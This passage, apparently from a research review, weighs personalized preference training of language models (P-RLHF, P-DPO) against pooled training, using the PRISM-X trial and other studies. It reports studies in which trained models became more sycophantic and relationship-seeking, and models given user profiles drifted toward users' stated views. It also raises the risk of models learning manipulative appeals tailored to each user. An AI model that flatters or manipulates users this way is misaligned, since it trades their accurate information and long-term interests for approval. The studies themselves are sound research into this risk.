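Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personalisation within bounds* that developers typically pooled feedback from fewer than 100 crowdworkers, mostly in the US. In one OpenAI project, five contractors supplied half of the data. Kirk and colleagues call the result "implicit personalisation" because the model is fitted to those workers and to the instructions they received. This strengthens Liu Leqi's case, because even the majority in the data may be a minority among users.

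Kirk and colleagues are far more worried about explicit personalization than Li and colleagues are. In their taxonomy, many risks come from the same source as a benefit. Users can come to rely too much on a more useful model, and they can more easily treat a model as a person and tell it secrets if it seems more empathetic. They save effort on prompts but do unpaid work by giving feedback. For society, better representation of different groups comes with a risk of polarization. The taxonomy also covers fraud and political persuasion, unequal access, lost jobs and the environmental harm from training and running more models.

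The risk of homogenization applies most directly to P-RLHF. Kirk and colleagues describe three forms of it, and each could arise in Li and colleagues' designs. Individual embeddings could make users more like their past selves, and shared cluster vectors could make them more like similar users. Users could also drift toward the system's defaults, which for a new user means the generic embedding.

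Kirk and colleagues propose limits in three tiers. National or international rules would set restrictions that nobody can switch off. Each company could then add its own restrictions or requirements, and users could adapt the model as they like within both sets of limits. P-RLHF provides only the third tier. Since a user's offset can cancel whatever users have in common, a developer would have to enforce the other two separately, for example by removing forbidden choices from the training data and testing the model's responses under many embeddings.

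Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, also defends personalization within such limits. Li and colleagues present preference uniformity as a poor assumption for matters such as style. Gârbacea goes further, arguing that no way of merging preferences is neutral between values, and claims that personalization helps minority users without making anyone else worse off. Gârbacea also answers six objections, and the answers on scale, shared standards and manipulation matter most here.

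Gârbacea responds to the concern about scale that one graphics processor can already serve thousands of small personal add-ons to a model, and that a few examples per user can be enough. The first point is convincing, and P-RLHF's embeddings are small too, but the second is less certain. Park and colleagues prove bounds on the error of grouping users that show a trade-off. With more groups, each group's model fits its members better but has less data to learn from. Their own experiment used the five busiest labelers in the summarization data, with 5,373 training comparisons each. Few ordinary users will supply that many. With too little data, a personal model could serve its user worse than the pooled one, which would contradict the claim that nobody loses.

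The objection about shared standards is that regulators can't hold a system to account if it behaves differently for everyone. Gârbacea calls this a false dichotomy, arguing that tone, format and level of detail may vary but accuracy and safety must not, and that value-laden topics need safeguards. This division works for clear cases, and inspectors could test whether safety stays constant by trying the same dangerous requests with many user profiles. It works less well for emphasis, which Gârbacea also allows to vary. A summary of a drug trial for someone who likes good news could leave out the side effects without containing a false sentence.

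Someone also has to set the limits. Gârbacea proposes doing this through open deliberation that people can contest. The outcome would bind everyone, so this is again a choice of one rule for people who disagree, and it raises the same questions about averages, worst-off groups and strategic voting. Personalization leaves fewer decisions to be shared, but those that remain are among the most disputed.

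Gârbacea's answer on manipulation is the weakest of the three. Gârbacea argues that making everyone use a model built for the majority is also a form of manipulation, and that the harms of refusing to personalize are certain while the risks of personalizing are manageable. A uniform model can influence people. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models increased the share of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%. But critics can more easily examine a message that everyone receives than one fitted to a single person's weak points, which nobody else might see. Gârbacea warns in the chapter on risks that a personalized model could learn which arguments and emotional appeals work best on each user. The proposed safeguards, such as profiles that users can inspect and delete, address this worry better than the comparison with uniform models does.

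### Whether preferences are the right target

These proposals all try to give people what they prefer, but differ over whose preferences count and how. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target, whether pooled across people or taken individually. They propose that an AI system follow standards that suit its social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated.

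Teaching, one of the uses that Li and colleagues suggest for P-RLHF, is an example. A student with a deadline may always choose a finished essay over a hint. Feedback from such students would train a model to write essays, whether it was pooled or used to personalize the model for each student. A good tutor gives the hint, because the tutor's job is to help the student learn. The comparisons record which response the student picked, but not whether the student would stand by that choice a year later. Gârbacea raises a related danger, that a system that satisfies people's current preferences too well may remove occasions that would have led them to revise those preferences.

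The best reply is that standards don't remove the disagreement. Parents, teachers and students may want different things from a tutor, so someone still has to combine their views. A standard also leaves many details open. A tutor who has to give hints can still give one student a diagram and another a worked example, and each student's past choices are good evidence about which to use.

Shirali and colleagues work within the preference-based approach but accept part of the criticism. They regard a model trained on combined preferences as a practical tool and warn against treating it as a statement of what a population values. The same caution applies to a user embedding, which predicts what someone will choose. What people choose is probably close to what they want when the choice is about the length of a summary. The gap is likely to be wider for politics, health or learning, where people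 more often have reasons to wish they had chosen differently.

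## The evidence on what personalization gains and costs

Li and colleagues (2024) tested P-DPO in three experiments. The first two used artificial users with opposite tastes. The third used feedback from real people, but a language model judged the results. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu Leqi and colleagues (2026) had people judge the method themselves.

### Artificial minorities

In their first experiment, Li and colleagues turned the disagreement over the beach post into training data. They took the ten busiest labelers in OpenAI's summarization dataset and replaced their real choices, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. They trained the models on 23,299 of these comparisons, then checked how often each model gave the higher score to the summary that a labeler was set to prefer.

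| Model | Majority users | Minority users | Users not in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 75% | 25% | 55% |
| P-DPO, individual embeddings | 89% | 94% | 55% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 89% | 95% | 55% |

The 25% follows almost directly from the design. The two groups always want opposite summaries, so a single ranking that is right for one group in 75% of cases has to be wrong for the other about as often. P-DPO's ability to tell the groups apart from their choices alone is more informative. The conditions were favorable, since labelers made over 2,300 comparisons each on average and their preferences never changed. New users, who get only the generic embedding, gained nothing.

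Li and colleagues also had the model summarize 50 posts for each labeler. For the three minority labelers, every summary was empty. Li and colleagues consider this correct, because if a user always prefers the shorter of two summaries, the fitted reward is highest for a summary of length zero. The training data contained no empty summaries, so they conclude that the model must have extrapolated the preference.

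The reasoning is valid for the simulated rule, but hardly for a person. Someone who always picks the shorter of two summaries still wants to know what the post is about, and would presumably choose any decent summary over a blank page. The comparisons never included that choice, so they fit a limited preference for brevity as well as an unlimited one. The model learned the unlimited one, which matched the feedback perfectly but would have made the model useless to the user. Pooled training could fail in the same way if everyone preferred short summaries, but here the majority's choices kept ordinary DPO from going that far, and personalization removes their influence.

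The second experiment used P-SOUPS, a dataset in which GPT-4 chose between responses while following one of six preference profiles. The profiles form three opposed pairs, which concern expertise, informativeness and style. Li and colleagues treated each profile as a user and trained P-DPO on the choices alone. On 50 new prompts, GPT-4 preferred P-DPO's responses to those of ordinary DPO in an average of 91% of cases, with a range from 63% for one user to 100% for three others. It also preferred P-DPO's responses 70% of the time to those of P-DPO's starting model when that model's prompt stated the user's actual preference. This supports the claim that a model can learn preferences from users' choices without being told them. However, GPT-4 both made the original choices and judged the results, and the prompted model had only 7 billion parameters.

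*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an independent comparison of eight methods on three datasets, found less favorable results for minority users. One of the methods was the reward-model version of Li and colleagues' approach, which puts the user embedding into a reward model instead of the language model. It was the most accurate method on every dataset when trained on all the data, but with only 1,000 samples from P-SOUPS it predicted 55% of choices, compared with 74% for separate reward models trained on each user's own data.

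In one of the datasets, Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users, and one of them agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. A pooled reward model correctly predicted this minority user's choices 35% of the time, the personalized model 57%, and a separate reward model 71%. The personalized model was therefore much better than the pooled one for this user but only slightly better than chance, while its accuracy for the other seven users was 83% to 95%. Presumably the parts of the model that all users share had learned mostly from those seven. Another method, Group Preference Optimization, reached 81% for the minority user but fell below 50% for two of the others.

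### Tests with real people

For their third experiment, Li and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between people and 21 language models from 2023. Up to four models answered each opening prompt. The participant rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. Despite its global reach, the sample leans toward White, Western and English-speaking people.

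Li and colleagues gave ordinary DPO and P-DPO the same texts about each participant, so P-DPO's only advantage was the learned embedding. GPT-4o role-played the participants to compare responses. Different versions of P-DPO won 62% to 66% of the comparisons with ordinary DPO, and 61% to 62% of those with the responses the participants themselves had preferred in 2023.

These results are weak evidence. They rest on 76 samples from 20 users, so chance alone could shift them by about 11 points either way. Ties also counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. A version of P-DPO without the participants' texts won 51% on the same users, though it won 65% in a larger test with 256 samples from 70 users.

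For PRISM-X, 530 of the original participants returned in September 2025. Each held conversations with four models on four topics, without knowing which model was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.
- The pooled model was the same model after ordinary DPO on all participants' PRISM feedback.
- The personalized model was the same model after P-DPO, with the participant's own embedding.
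- The prompted model had no extra training but received a description of the participant in its instructions.

After seeing one reply from each of the four models, participants picked the personalized model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the base model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the personalized model 5.8 points above the base model on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from training on everyone's feedback. The 1.5-point gap between the personalized and pooled models was statistically significant, but the difference between them when participants ranked all four models was not.

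This is far less than the 2024 experiments suggested, and it shows that pooling did little harm to the typical user of this dataset. It doesn't refute Liu Leqi's argument about minority users, because the figures are averages over all participants, and a large gain for a few dissenters would barely change them. The prompted model's poor performance is weaker evidence about personalization in commercial products, because Kirk and colleagues used small open models with simple prompts, and much of the penalty came from shorter replies.

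They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, which tests the kind of judge that Li and colleagues had relied on. Given a participant's own conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favorite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It also ranked the pooled model above the personalized one, reversing the human result. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it got the overall order right but matched individual favorites only 32% of the time. A simulated user can apparently show that one model is much better than another, but is unreliable for a difference as small as the one between P-DPO and ordinary DPO.

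### How much people disagree

Personalization can only help where people want different things, and the test datasets vary widely in how often they do. Dong and colleagues found that at least one user dissented in 100% of comparisons in P-SOUPS, 87% in Personal-LLM and 49% in the summarization data, the only one of the three with human choices. Moving from a pooled to a personalized reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 86% in P-SOUPS and from 64% to 68% in the summarization data. A simple majority vote already matched each of the five busiest summarization labelers in 81% to 87% of cases.

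However, that agreement arose partly because OpenAI had trained those labelers to follow the researchers' standard, so their choices show little about readers who are free to follow their own taste. The PRISM participants were free to do so, and personalization still helped only a little.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may overlap more than expected, and point out that people with different tastes often ask different questions. If programmers like terse answers and mostly ask about code, a pooled model can learn to answer questions about code tersely without knowing who is asking. The assumption of preference uniformity is then false but fairly harmless. But the pooled model doesn't help two people who ask the same question and want opposite answers, like the two readers of the beach post.

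The small amount of data per person may be another reason. The average PRISM participant judged responses in about 18 conversation turns, less than a hundredth of what each labeler supplied in the first P-DPO experiment. Dong and colleagues consider PRISM too small to model individuals well. The two-year gap between the feedback and the test probably mattered less, since 92% of the returning participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 still described their preferences.

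Some disagreement also comes from people being inconsistent. In PRISM-X, participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and their top-rated conversation was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time. A user embedding cannot capture the part of a person's choice that they would not repeat a minute later.

Extracting accurate facts about users is also harder when the conversations are real. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, studied systems that extract facts about a user from old conversations and use them in new replies. Human raters found problems with an additional 22% of the extracted facts when the conversations came from real people instead of synthetic datasets. More than half of the facts that raters were unsure about were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user is learning French.

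The models then used too many of these facts. They selected 40% to 60% of them for a new prompt, while raters considered about 20% relevant. Even when Zhang and colleagues supplied only the facts that people had judged relevant, raters found 54.6% of the personalized replies no better than a generic one. Language models acting as judges rated the personalized replies more favorably. The three human raters agreed with one another only moderately, and they were not the users themselves, who might have welcomed replies that the raters didn't.

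### The cost of preference training

Dong and colleagues coined the term "personalization tax" for the loss of safety or general ability that can follow from fitting a model to one person. They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, trained a separate copy on each user's choices, and tested the copies on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. They report declines of up to 20%.

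The detailed results tell a different story about the cause. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the datasets.

| Reward model | P-SOUPS: safety | P-SOUPS: reasoning | Personal-LLM: safety | Personal-LLM: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 92 | 84 | 92 | 84 |
| Separate model for each user | 82 | 77 | 88 | 83 |
| One pooled model | 70 | 58 | 83 | 75 |

The separate models' 20-point drop was in ordinary chat, and they lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. The pooled model lost more in every category. On the summarization data, the separate models lost nothing on safety or reasoning. So the damage seems to come from further training on choices that have little to do with safety, and contradictory choices make it worse. If anything, these figures favor personalization over pooling. But Dong and colleagues did not run this test on the personalized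 reward model, and a reward model's mistakes are only an indirect sign of how a chatbot would behave, so it is still unclear whether P-RLHF weakens a chatbot's safety.

PRISM-X provides more direct evidence of a drawback, though again pooled training has it too. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the replies on 10-point scales. Together, the pooled and personalized models scored 0.5 points higher on sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, than the models not trained on PRISM. They also scored 0.6 points higher on relationship-seeking, which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences.

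With length and the other traits held constant, participants' ratings were 2.25 points higher for each additional point of sycophancy. Participants also liked longer replies, which both trained models wrote. The personalized model still led the base model after a correction for length. Training on people's choices thus produced more of what they reward in a short conversation, including things that may be bad for them over months. A personalized model could in principle give the most flattery to the users who enjoy it most, but the combined figures don't show whether P-DPO did so.

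### The cost of profiles and memory

Commercial systems typically personalize by putting information about the user into the prompt, without retraining the model on that person's choices. The harms of this approach don't necessarily carry over to preference training, but they are relevant to P-RLHF because it also gives the model any text users have written about themselves.

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a profile, with memories of earlier conversations, or with both. The profiles covered ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and a stated preference.

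One problem was irrelevant personal references. When a user with the profile of a retired police officer asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 said it was rather like crime statistics. Memories alone caused few such references in most models. Profiles also lowered accuracy on standard test questions by up to 4.3%.

A second problem was that personalization narrowed the advice. Wang and colleagues collected the possible answers to 100 requests for advice and marked which ones would be useful to each user. Over 20 attempts, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options when it knew nothing about the user, and 34% when it had the user's profile. The options it left out depended partly on attributes such as the user's gender and age. A user may prefer a short, tailored list, but not one based on a stereotype.

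The effect on sycophancy was the largest. On a scale where 100 means no drift toward the user's views, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55 without a profile and 1 with one. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in the profile, 95% of the responses switched to the opposite side, which is strong evidence that the stated preference was driving the answer.

Wang and colleagues report that giving models a user profile lowered their scores by an average of 46% for irrelevant references, 42% for narrowing and 62% for sycophancy. The 46% figure exaggerates the difference, because a model without a profile has no personal details to mention. Language models did most of the grading, although human annotators agreed with 84% to 90% of the judgments they checked. When Claude Haiku 4.5 first had to consider whether it needed the user's information, its score for irrelevant references rose from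 16 to 91 out of 100, but its coverage of useful options rose only from 31% to 39%.

These are changes in what models write. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Google DeepMind of the effects on people. The 992 participants talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received a summary of a long survey the participant had filled in, another's received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third's received neither.

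Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but it did not significantly affect how close they felt to the chatbot, how much they regretted sharing information, or how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted in a test of over-reliance. Participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by. The group without personalization became less comfortable asking human experts for advice, while the survey group's comfort held steady, which is a point in favor of that form of personalization.

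The group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations showed small signs of influence. Its members accepted somewhat more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions and, from day to day, increased faster in how much they revealed about themselves, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. Akbulut and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory. They designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones, and five days on assigned topics is a short time for dependence to develop. They also instructed the chatbots not to heighten emotional content, a precaution that other systems may lack. They warn that a model fine-tuned on user data might affect people differently from one given that data only in its prompt.
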